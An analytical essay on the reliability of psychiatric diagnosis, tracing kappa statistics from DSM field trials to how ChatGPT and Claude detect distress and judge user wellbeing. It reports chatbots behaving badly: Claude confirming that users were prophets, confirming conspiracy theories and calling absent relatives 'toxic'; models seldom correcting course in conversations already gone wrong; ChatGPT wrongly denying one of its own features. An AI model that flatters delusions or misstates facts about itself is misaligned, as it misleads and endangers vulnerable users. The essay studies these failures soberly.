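In *Remembering Robert Kendell* (Cooper and Sartorius, 2003), the British psychiatrist John Cooper recalls that, to anyone who worked on both sides of the Atlantic in the 1950s, American psychiatrists seemed to diagnose schizophrenia in almost every seriously ill patient. In 1961 Morton Kramer, of the National Institute of Mental Health, published admission figures for state mental hospitals in which the American rate for schizophrenia was about five times the British rate at most ages. The figures could not show whether the patients differed or only the way doctors diagnosed them.

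Cooper and Kendell belonged to a joint American and British project that tried to separate these explanations. For *The Diagnostic Criteria of American and British Psychiatrists*, Kendell and colleagues (1971) showed videotaped interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, to large audiences of trained psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. Since everyone watched the same interviews, any difference in diagnosis had to come from the psychiatrists. The two groups disagreed sharply about some patients. The American concept of schizophrenia included part of what the British called depression and much of what they called mania, neurosis or personality disorder.

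This explained only part of the gap. Cooper and colleagues compared consecutive admissions to an American and an English hospital and found that the project's diagnoses differed less between the two than the hospitals' own diagnoses did. But they also concluded that the patients differed somewhat.

A study only in New York might have missed the problem, because two psychiatrists who had both learned the broad idea of schizophrenia could easily agree. So could two in London who had learned the narrow one. The tapes also couldn't show which idea was better. Psychiatrists needed outside evidence for that, such as which patients improved on lithium.

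### Correcting for chance

Agreement within one country was modest too. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Beck, Ward and colleagues (1962) had pairs of psychiatrists examine 153 patients independently. The pairs gave the same specific diagnosis in 54 per cent of cases, and in 81 per cent of cases where both psychiatrists felt certain.

A raw percentage like this is hard to judge, because some agreement is luck. If nearly everyone on a ward has schizophrenia, two doctors who write "schizophrenia" on every chart without looking up will nearly always agree. Kappa corrects for this:

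kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each marked as many cases as they actually did but picked them at random. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they always agreed.

Suppose two clinicians each decide which of 200 people need help, and they agree about 150, or 75 per cent. If each says yes to half, they would agree by chance 50 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 for yes, plus 0.5 × 0.5 for no), so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.50. Each clinician picks 100 people, and they have 75 in common. If each says yes to only 20 per cent, they would agree by chance 68 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 plus 0.8 × 0.8), mostly because both usually say no. Kappa then falls to (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22, and each clinician picks 40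 people, with only 15 in common.

In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, researchers interviewed 60 people twice. The two interviews agreed on whether the person had social anxiety disorder in 80 per cent of cases, but kappa was only 0.29. Sixteen people received the diagnosis at least once, and only four of them received it both times. Anxiety disorders as a group were more common, and for these agreement was slightly lower, at 78.3 per cent, but kappa was 0.55.

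Because kappa depends on how common a condition is, equally careful clinicians can get different values in different clinics. Comparing kappas across studies is therefore risky, though psychiatrists have often done it.

### Spitzer's diagnosis of psychiatry

Robert Spitzer drafted the APA's proposal on homosexuality in 1973. The next year, in *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, Spitzer and Fleiss (1974) used kappa to reassess six older studies. They called reliability satisfactory for only three categories: mental deficiency, organic brain syndrome and alcoholism. They rated it no better than fair for psychosis and schizophrenia, and poor for the rest. They acknowledged that a reliable system might not be valid, "but assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid".

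Spitzer and Fleiss's figures were less dismal than this verdict suggests. Kirk and Kutchins's *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM* (1994) reports that the kappas for 18 categories ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with an average of 0.52. Spitzer and Fleiss had no established scale for interpreting kappa, so they chose the labels themselves and could have given 0.60 any of them. They could also have stressed that psychiatrists agreed more often than chance would predict in every category. Spitzer had a reason to emphasise the bad news, since he and his colleagues were already developing a remedy and he was about to take charge of DSM-III.

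Kirk and Kutchins add that critics such as Szasz and the gay activists had mainly attacked the validity of psychiatric diagnosis. Research psychiatrists concentrated on reliability instead, because it was easier to explain and looked easier to fix. Starting with reliability also made scientific sense, because if two doctors cannot agree on who has schizophrenia, researchers will struggle to find out which drug treats it.

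Spitzer and Fleiss's claim that an unreliable diagnostic system must be invalid is a little too strong. If raters' errors differ, the average of many ratings may be fairly accurate even though no single rating can be trusted. Low reliability still limits how much anyone should rely on a single judgement, which is a serious problem because a patient usually gets only one.

### Explicit criteria and DSM-III

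Beck and his colleagues had traced some of the disagreement to how psychiatrists gathered and weighed information, and more of it to vague definitions. Under the system of the time, clinicians looked for the description the patient most resembled. Spitzer and Fleiss recommended structured interviews, which cover the same topics in the same order with every patient, and explicit criteria like those a group in St Louis had written for 16 diagnoses.

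To diagnose depression under the St Louis rules, a clinician had to find a low mood, an illness of at least a month with no earlier psychiatric condition, and five of eight listed symptoms, such as poor sleep or guilt. Spitzer and Fleiss reported that 20 to 30 per cent of newly admitted in-patients ended up as "undiagnosed" because they did not meet the rules for any condition.

DSM-III, which the APA published in 1980, gave explicit criteria for its disorders, and its field trials seemed to vindicate the approach. *DSM-III field trials* (Spitzer, Forman and Nee, 1979) reported an overall kappa of 0.78 for the main psychiatric disorders in 281 adults when two clinicians took part in the same interview, and 0.66 when they held separate ones. Separate interviews can lower agreement because a patient may tell one doctor about hearing voices and not mention them to the next.

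The psychiatrist Gerald Klerman wrote that the reliability problem had been solved "in principle". Kirk and Kutchins thought the evidence was much weaker than he suggested. The DSM-III trials measured agreement on broad classes, so two clinicians counted as agreeing perfectly even if one diagnosed a paranoid personality disorder and the other a narcissistic one. Six of the kappas for children were a perfect 1.0, but three of these were based on a single child each. Nobody had tested DSM-III directly against an earlier edition.

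In 1992 some of the manual's developers published a more demanding study of the next version, DSM-III-R. They selected experienced interviewers, trained them repeatedly and gave them a structured interview to follow. The average kappa was 0.61 among 390 patients and 0.37 among 202 people outside psychiatric care. Kirk and Kutchins concluded that reliability had barely improved in thirty years. Their conclusion is also unproven, because they compared kappas from different studies, but the burden of proof was on those who had announced success.

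### The DSM-5 field trials

The APA tried to make the trials for DSM-5 more like ordinary practice. At eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada, it randomly assigned patients to two clinicians, who interviewed them separately in their usual way without knowing any earlier diagnosis. It did not exclude patients who had several disorders at once. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, reported kappas for 23 diagnoses, including these:

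| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% confidence interval | The researchers' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (including dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 | Very good |
| Autism spectrum disorder, in children | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.79 | Very good |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | Good |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.54 | Good |
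| Major depressive disorder, in adults | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, in adults (proposed) | −0.004 | −0.10 to 0.09 | Unacceptable |

David Kupfer, chair of the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News in 2012 that the results showed "good to very good reliability of most diagnoses". The researchers had labelled reliability good or very good for 14 of the 23 diagnoses. But in *How Reliable is the DSM-5?* (2014), the philosopher Rachel Cooper points out that in the DSM-III trials Spitzer had called agreement good only if kappa reached 0.7. Only major neurocognitive disorder would have met that standard. Before the results came out, members of the DSM-5 task force had written that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous" and that values between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable,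 and Spitzer was among those who objected.

Rachel Cooper also warns against comparing the DSM-5 trials directly with the DSM-III trials. The DSM-5 clinicians had to agree on specific disorders such as binge eating, while the DSM-III clinicians only had to agree on eating disorders in general. Up to two weeks passed between the DSM-5 interviews, and a patient can change in that time. The APA could have settled the question by testing DSM-IV and DSM-5 criteria side by side, but decided this would make the trials too cumbersome.

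The symptom list for depression had not changed since DSM-IV, so new wording does not explain the low agreement. Regier and his colleagues blamed the low kappa largely on patients with more than one disorder. Suppose a veteran has nightmares, drinks heavily, sleeps badly and feels hopeless. One clinician may diagnose PTSD, depression and an alcohol problem, while another decides that PTSD accounts for everything. They agree only about PTSD. Agreement also varied by clinic. The kappa for bipolar disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, though clinicians at both used the same criteria.

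This means that a second clinician would often have given the same patient a different diagnosis, not that depression isn't real. How much that matters depends on how the diagnosis is used. Rachel Cooper gives the example of a marriage counsellor who offers every client the same kind of talking therapy and needs a diagnosis only for the insurance form. If a colleague would have written "anxiety" instead of "depression", little harm is done. A drug trial needs much better agreement, and so does any decision that could hurt the person if it is wrong.

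### Clinicians who grade a chatbot

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a review by psychiatrists and psychologists of more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses in conversations about serious mental health problems. They agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a response was desirable. The same arithmetic applies here, although they were judging the chatbot's responses rather than diagnosing users.

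OpenAI published neither a kappa nor the marginal rates needed to calculate one, meaning how often each clinician called a response undesirable. If the clinicians rejected half of the responses, 71 to 77 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they rejected only 20 per cent, it would be 0.09 to 0.28, no higher than the DSM-5 results for depression. The clinicians may well have rejected many responses, because OpenAI was testing difficult conversations, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

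OpenAI described the agreement as "fair". On one common scale that Rachel Cooper cites, fair means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. On another, the range from 0.40 to 0.75 is "fair to good". OpenAI did not say which scale it meant, if any.

OpenAI acknowledged that experts sometimes disagree about the best response, and said it measures this disagreement to learn where professional opinions differ. Disagreements can have different causes. One clinician may have overlooked a hint that the user was thinking of suicide, in which case better instructions or more time would help. Or both may have read the conversation carefully and differ about how far a chatbot should press a lonely person to see other people. More training could get those two clinicians to agree, but it would do so by teaching one of them the other's norm.

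### Lin's 880 software raters

Software could in principle solve the old problem of doctors disagreeing, because the same program can rate every patient. Baihan Lin, of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, tested this in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (October 2026) by keeping the interview the same and changing the rater, much as the 1971 videotape study had done.

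Lin used transcripts of 189 interviews with adults, conducted by an animated character that a human operator controlled. Before the interview, each participant had filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores eight symptoms of depression for a total of 0 to 24. A total of 10 or more counts as a positive screen, and 30.2 per cent of participants had one. Lin asked 11 language models to estimate these scores from the transcripts. He varied the wording of the request, the answer format, the scoring method and whether the model read the whole conversation or only the participant's words. The combinations made 880 raters, each of which a developer could plausibly have chosen.

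The choice of model explained 30.0 per cent of the variance in the symptom scores, and stable differences between the participants explained 10.5 per cent. When Lin counted every component that involved the participants, such as a model's tendency to score certain people higher, their share was still only 31 per cent.

At the cut-off of 10, none of the 189 participants got the same result from all 880 raters. Exactly half of the raters gave a positive screen to one participant whose own answers scored 5, which suggests mild symptoms. Many raters were inaccurate, so Lin set a minimum accuracy of 70 per cent, measured by how often a rater scored a person with a positive screen higher than a person without one. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The 540 raters that met this minimum still disagreed with one another on an average of 40 per cent of participants. In 86 further interviews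 from the same laboratory, the figure was again 40 per cent.

This is possible because a rater can put people in roughly the right order and still set the cutoff too high or too low. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people almost equally well. Out of every 100 people, 30 had screened positive. The Qwen version would flag 24 people and miss 14 of those 30, while the Mistral version would flag 80 and miss only one. Trivial choices also had large effects. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A stood for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points.

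Lin used the questionnaire results of 40 participants to move each rater's cut-off, so that it flagged about as many people as had screened positive. For the remaining participants, accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent, and the share of people about whom raters made opposite decisions halved, from 40 to 20 per cent. But a new cut-off changes only how many people a rater flags, not the order in which it ranks them. If a clinic had a fixed number of appointments, changing the model would therefore still give some of them to different people.

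Another of Lin's repairs cut disagreement further, to 16 per cent, but the typical rater then identified only 42 per cent of the people who had screened positive. Agreement can rise because raters all miss the same people.

Most of Lin's raters were internally consistent, in that their scores for the eight symptoms fitted together well, but this had almost no relation to accuracy (a correlation of 0.02). A model can base all eight scores on one overall judgement of a person, even if that judgement is wrong. Agreement between different wordings of the same request was a better guide to accuracy (a correlation of 0.71), though it mainly exposed fragile raters and did not pick out any that were better than a sensible default. When every rater had to select the same number of people, good raters disagreed with one another on about 18 per cent of participants and with the questionnaire on about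 24 per cent, so they shared some of their errors.

Lin tested only small open models, with at most 21 billion parameters, and did not let them reason before answering. The strongest systems of 2026 may do considerably better, though within his sample larger models were better only at ranking people, not at setting the threshold. The PHQ-8 is a questionnaire, not a diagnosis. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so nobody knows whether psychiatrists would have disagreed less. Lin devised the recalibration analyses after seeing the main results and describes them as exploratory.

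Lin could see the disagreement because he had hundreds of raters assess the same interviews. A company that gives every user the same model has only one rater. That model's judgements may look very consistent, much as American diagnoses of schizophrenia might have looked to someone who had never compared them with British ones.

### Agreeing on a mistake

In 1970, two psychiatrists who separately questioned the same man about his sex life would nearly always have agreed on whether he was homosexual. If the APA had run a field trial of that diagnosis with willing patients, the kappa would probably have been higher than any in the DSM-5 trials. But the APA could not have learned from it whether homosexuality was an illness, because both psychiatrists would have taken that from the manual. Depression had a kappa of only 0.28 in the DSM-5 trials, yet it has a far better claim to be in the DSM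 than homosexuality did.

Explicit criteria make it easier for raters to agree on who fits a category, but they do not show that the category should exist. DSM-III told clinicians what to look for when diagnosing "ego-dystonic homosexuality", but the objection to this diagnosis was that it should not be in the manual at all. The St Louis group had limited its criteria to the few diagnoses for which it thought the evidence was strong, whereas Spitzer's task force used the same format for a much longer list.

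The DSM-5 researchers understood that reliability was not enough. Regier and his colleagues give the example of fever, which doctors can measure very consistently although it does not pick out a single disease. They list better tests of a category, such as whether the people in it have a similar course of illness, respond to the same treatment, have relatives with the same condition or share a laboratory finding. These tests can show that the people in a category have something in common, but not that they have a disorder. Left-handedness, for example, runs in families, usually lasts for life and is easy to detect, but hardly anyone now thinks it needs treatment.

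The same gap would remain if OpenAI's clinicians agreed about every response. Suppose they all approved when the chatbot urged a man who preferred its company to spend more time with other people. They might know of good evidence that isolation would make him worse, or they might have learned the same assumption about how much company a healthy person wants. Their agreement would be 100 per cent in both cases. To tell which was true, researchers would have to follow users who received different advice and include people who live alone and are content, much as Evelyn Hooker looked for gay men outside the clinic.

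## Where AI systems judge wellbeing and what they do next

A chatbot may learn from its training text to urge lonely people to see their friends, but developers now also teach such responses on purpose. In October 2025, OpenAI described how it does this for ChatGPT, from the written definition of distress to the reply a user sees.

### From a definition to a reply

OpenAI's staff first listed the kinds of harm that might occur, then began measuring them with tests, user research and data from real conversations. They asked outside mental health experts to review the definitions. They then trained the model further, changed the product and measured again.

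The definitions went into detailed guides that OpenAI calls taxonomies. For each kind of sensitive conversation, a taxonomy describes the warning signs and the replies OpenAI does and does not want. Developers use the taxonomy to train the model and later to grade it.

The first taxonomy covers psychosis and mania, along with milder signs such as an isolated delusion. The second covers suicide and self-harm, including indirect hints. The third covers emotional reliance on AI. It separates healthy use from signs that an exclusive attachment to the model is harming someone's relationships, wellbeing or ability to meet their obligations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal replies, rated different models' replies or gave advice.

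OpenAI summarised the taxonomies in its post without printing them, so outsiders have to infer part of the standard from the sample replies. In one sample, a frightened user believes that aircraft over the house are stealing and inserting thoughts, and begs for help. The approved reply acknowledges the fear, denies that any aircraft can do this, offers calming exercises and suggests talking to a doctor, a therapist or a friend. Few people would object to that, because the belief is false and the user is suffering and has asked for help.

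The sample on emotional reliance is harder to judge. A user remarks that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The approved reply is friendly, but it says "you deserve connection with others too" and explains that the chatbot is there to add to what people give, not to replace them. It ends by asking what makes these conversations easier, which lets the user give an answer the developers had not thought of. Still, the user had mentioned only a preference. OpenAI's definition refers to harm to relationships or wellbeing, or neglect of obligations, and the remark showed none of these.

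### What the compliance scores measure

OpenAI reported these figures for the three areas. The automated scores are for the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared the October version with GPT-4o, an older model.

| Area | Users showing signs in a given week | Messages showing signs | Automated compliance score, August and October | Fall in undesired replies, as rated by clinicians |
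|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27%, then 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77%, then 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50%, then 97% | 42% |

A reply counts as compliant if it agrees with OpenAI's own taxonomy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports nearly identical scores for psychosis and mania and for emotional reliance, but describes them as the share of replies that contained nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. Language models graded the replies. A reply can avoid all disallowed content and still be of no use to the user, and neither document reports what happened to any user afterwards.

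The low scores for August also need to be read with caution, because OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. It warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Almost any new model would do better on conversations chosen because earlier models failed them. That probably explains some of the improvement, but it can hardly account for the whole rise from 27 to 92 per cent.

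By the automated measure, the share of bad replies about emotional reliance fell by 94 per cent, from 50 to 3 per cent, while the clinicians found a drop of 42 per cent. The two comparisons used different older models, so the gap does not prove that the automated graders were lenient. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so no model could have satisfied all of them. A model can still score 97 per cent on the automated measure because the taxonomy already settles the points on which the clinicians differed.

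OpenAI has since made the tests for mental health and emotional reliance part of the checks it runs before releasing a model, beginning with GPT-5.1.

### Rare conditions and false alarms

OpenAI cautioned that its prevalence figures might change significantly, because small differences in measurement matter a lot when the thing measured is rare. Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, roughly its size in late 2025, and 0.07 per cent of them, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector with a sensitivity of 90 per cent will flag 504,000 of them.

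The detector's specificity is the share of everyone else that it does not flag. If that is 99.9 per cent, the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand of the remaining 799 million users, or about 800,000 people, and only 39 per cent of its flags are correct. If specificity is 99 per cent, which would be excellent for most medical tests, it wrongly flags about 8 million people and only 6 per cent of its flags are correct.

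OpenAI did not publish its error rates, so the ones here are invented. It did write in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

OpenAI's figure of 0.07 per cent may also include false alarms. A detector with 99.9 per cent specificity would flag about 0.1 per cent of users even if none of them were ill, which is more than OpenAI reported. So either its detector has higher specificity than that or it corrected the figure for false alarms. If it made no correction and specificity was 99.95 per cent, 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points would be false alarms, and the true rate would be about 0.02 per cent. A user who sends a hundred messages a week gives the detector a hundred chances to make a mistake, so its specificity on each message has to be higher still.

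The harm from wrongly flagging someone depends on what the system does next. Showing them an unnecessary helpline number wastes a few seconds of their time. Messaging their mother is a more serious error, and a system that notified families after every flag would needlessly alarm many of them.

### Sophie Rottenberg and the case for intervening

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents and best friend did not know how bad things had become, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations in which ChatGPT had acted as a therapist called Harry. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the chatbot recommended 988, the American crisis line, but nobody knows whether she contacted it.

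Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Nobody can check this, because nobody knows whom Rottenberg would have told without it. But a human therapist who had heard what was in those pages would have been expected to assess the danger and act on it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to reach a human who can assess the risk and connect them with care. Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue. Other families have sued, alleging that chatbots led their relatives to suicide or supported them in it.

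NPR estimated that more than 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT, by applying OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent to 900 million users. OpenAI cannot avoid having a standard, because letting its chatbot carry on as usual when someone describes a plan to die is also a choice about how to respond. The evidence from Rottenberg's laptop suggests that just naming a helpline may not be enough.

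### Telling someone else

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a feature that lets an adult ChatGPT user name one other adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm has come up and encouraging them to check in.

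This design deals with several of the problems above. Human reviewers can remove many false flags before anyone else hears of them. The user also agreed to the arrangement beforehand, so the standard is partly their own. Szasz asked whose norm a psychiatrist was enforcing when a patient's family had arranged the visit, and that objection has much less force here.

People who have been suicidal had asked for something similar. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist whose organisation runs peer support groups, held focus groups with members who use chatbots. They wanted to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Whiteside tried Trusted Contact and found it simple to set up, though she thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset.

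Trusted Contact protects only users who know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee checked how users would learn of it. Neither she nor her editor had seen it mentioned. A colleague opened a new account, chose a voice and heard nothing about the feature during set-up. When she asked directly, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of a different app, and it acknowledged the feature only after Chatterjee corrected it. OpenAI replied that Trusted Contact did not yet work with voice, and that in typed conversations ChatGPT "may" suggest it to a user in distress. The company told NPR that adoption was good but would not give a number.

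Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them, so they may not want to name anyone. Better publicity would not solve this problem. Rottenberg had hidden her state from everyone close to her, and it is far from certain that she would have signed up.

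A week after announcing Trusted Contact, OpenAI said that a separate model now writes short notes, called safety summaries, when a conversation contains signs of serious danger. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations. For example, someone who asks an ordinary question about medicines on Thursday may get a more cautious answer because of what they wrote on Monday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies about suicide and self-harm improved by 39 per cent in difficult test cases spread over several conversations, but it does not give the starting rate.

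In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored higher for relevance (4.93 out of 5) than for factual accuracy (4.34). OpenAI restricts them to acute risks such as suicide and violence and keeps them only for a limited time, which reduces the harm an error can do. Its announcement does not mention any way for users to read or correct them. In many countries, patients can at least find out that a note exists in their medical record.

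When the user is a teenager, the alert goes to a parent. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, last updated in October 2026, used more than 4,000 prompts to test ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a teen version that August. Testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only on accounts that already had weeks of such conversations. After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have.

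The Youth AI Safety Institute, which takes some of its funding from companies whose products it tests, concluded that the alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If that is right, the aim may be to reduce false alarms. Requiring several warning signs is a standard way to do that, but it means missing a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time. OpenAI can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, and parents could rely more on the alerts if they knew which choice it had made.

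### Anthropic's classifier and banner

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a separate small AI model, called a classifier, to scan chats for signs of suicide or self-harm. When the classifier finds some, a banner appears with helplines for the user's country. Anthropic also has the classifier flag fictional scenarios about suicide, so a novelist writing about suicide may see the banner too.

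Anthropic accepts false alarms. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the company would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than fail someone who could use it. A user can dismiss the banner for about two hours, and there are no consequences for the account. Because a false alarm does so little harm, even a large number is easy to defend. The same reasoning would not justify a low threshold for Trusted Contact, or for a chatbot that keeps steering a conversation back to therapy.

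Claude's own replies come from training and from a set of standing instructions called a system prompt. Anthropic reported that its three newest models at the time responded appropriately to between 98.6 and 99.3 per cent of single messages that showed clear risk. They refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86 per cent of the time, and its predecessor Opus 4.1 did so 56 per cent of the time. As OpenAI did for its scores, Anthropic decided what counted as appropriate, with advice from experts.

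Anthropic also looked at flattery, which is dangerous when a user is losing touch with reality. It gave its models older conversations that might already have gone wrong and checked whether they changed course. Opus 4.5 did so appropriately only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, found that users could find this excessive, and deliberately reduced the tendency in Opus. It made different choices for two models in the same family about how often a chatbot should contradict its user, which is partly a question of manners.

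A standard can also change unintentionally. In the report on its 2026 models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that some of their responses about suicide and self-harm had got worse. It dealt with most of this by editing the system prompt while it worked on a fix in training. This was much quicker than any correction the APA has made to the DSM, but the same method means a few sentences written inside one company can change what a very large number of distressed people are told.

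### Rating 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto studied whether chatbots were disempowering their users. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They considered a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality were inaccurate, their value judgements were not really their own, or their actions did not fit their values. Since a transcript seldom reveals what someone values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

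One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had already acted on a distorted belief. Some people had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude confirmed. Others had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

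The evidence that the model's ratings are accurate is weaker than it sounds. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of them fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A rater that called every conversation mild would be within one level unless the human had chosen severe. With rates below one in a thousand, a few false positives could also change the totals substantially.

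Sharma and colleagues treat reliance on a chatbot more cautiously than OpenAI does in its taxonomy. They class reliance, attachment and vulnerability as "amplifying factors", which may make disempowerment more likely but are not a form of it. They point out that people are right to treat doctors as authorities. On this view, a woman who talks to Claude every evening has a problem only if the habit leads her to believe falsehoods or act against her own values. The researchers found that conversations with stronger signs of reliance more often had the potential to disempower, but this is a correlation, and a person in crisis may well turn to a chatbot more.

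The researchers could not avoid contested norms altogether. In one group of severe cases, Claude confirmed, often in capital letters, that users were prophets, shamans or divine beings, and did not suggest professional help. The researchers also counted tarot readings as one way a chatbot may distort reality. Many people belong to religious traditions that treat a calling from God as an honour, not a symptom, and plenty of others consult tarot cards without harm.

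However, the objection to what Claude did in these cases does not depend on a view about religion. A chatbot cannot know that somebody is a prophet, so it should not confirm it, and it can decline to do so without suggesting that the person is ill. The judgement becomes contested only when the reply is faulted for not referring the person to a professional, because that assumes an unusual belief is a reason to see one.

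Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude made wellbeing judgements about people who were not in the conversation. It told some users that a partner or relative was "narcissistic" or "toxic" after hearing only one side of a quarrel. Few clinicians would diagnose a stranger this way, and Anthropic says in its protocol on suicide risk that Claude is not intended to diagnose anyone.

Users' approval is no safeguard here. People gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so a developer who trained a model only to earn such ratings could make the problem worse. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings could also mean that many people sincerely want to be told what to do.

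### Benchmarks that treat the manuals as correct

Other researchers test whether language models can diagnose patients, usually with an answer key taken from the DSM or the ICD. For *MENTALBENCH* (2026), a psychiatrist helped turn the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders into a structured database. The researchers used it to generate 24,750 fictional cases, each with four possible diagnoses to choose from.

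Models did well when cases were written like tidy medical charts. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both got about 94 per cent of these right, and 90 and 91 per cent when a patient told the story in everyday language and left things out. They did much worse when the evidence fitted two disorders equally well and the correct answer was to name both. GPT-5.1 got 22 per cent of these cases right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 15 per cent, because models like these tended to commit to a single diagnosis. Many of the open models made the opposite mistake. When the evidence pointed to one disorder, they often kept a second that the DSM's rules excluded. They improved sharply when the instructions told them to give only one answer, so the number of disorders they diagnosed depended partly on how the question was phrased.

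All four answer options in *MENTALBENCH* were disorders, so no model could answer that the person was well. The paper describes its 3,450 cases written in everyday language as deliberately incomplete and below the DSM's thresholds, although experts checked that the intended diagnosis was still recognisable. A careful clinician might tell such a patient that it was too early to say, but a model gets the point for naming the intended disorder.

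Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MentalSeek-Dx*, collected 712 hospital records of real patients, and psychiatrists labelled each with one of 76 disorders from ICD-11. The best general model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the right disorder 60 per cent of the time and the right broad category, such as mood disorders, 81 per cent of the time. The psychiatrists agreed with each other with a kappa above 0.8, a level that members of the DSM-5 task force had called almost miraculous. But they were reading the same written records, and Sun and colleagues had removed the patients about whom psychiatrists disagree most, those with an ambiguous diagnosis or more than one disorder.

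Sun and colleagues then trained their own model, partly by rewarding it for reaching the ICD-11 answer, and it outperformed the others. Both benchmarks test whether a model can apply a manual's rules, which a clinic might reasonably want to know, but they cannot show whether the rules are right. A benchmark that used DSM-II as its answer key in 1970 would have marked a model wrong for finding no disorder in a contented gay man, and a developer who trained on it would have recorded the correction as progress.

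### Firm judgements and disputed ones

People widely agree that someone about to attempt suicide needs help. They disagree about assisted dying for the terminally ill, but hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should leave a desperate 29-year-old alone with a plan. The hard part is recognising the danger from text, and better detectors and human reviewers can help with that.

Reliance on a chatbot presents the reverse problem. It is easy to detect when users say openly that they prefer the chatbot to people, but whether anything is wrong is disputed. There would be more reason for concern if a user had stopped going to work or was using the chatbot in place of a doctor they needed. There might be less if they were housebound, or autistic and worn out by conversation with colleagues, and the chatbot was the easiest company they had. A developer who wants one rule for all these users has to decide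 how much human company a good life requires.

The same is true of grief. A widow might tell a chatbot, eight months after the funeral, that she still hears her husband's voice in the kitchen. Hearing voices can be a sign of psychosis, but it is also common after a death, and many people find it comforting. If the voice frightened her or told her to join him, the chatbot would have strong grounds to urge her to get help quickly. Without such signs, suggesting that she see a professional would rest on a view about how widows ought to feel, and the two diagnostic manuals disagree on how soon her grief could count as a disorder.

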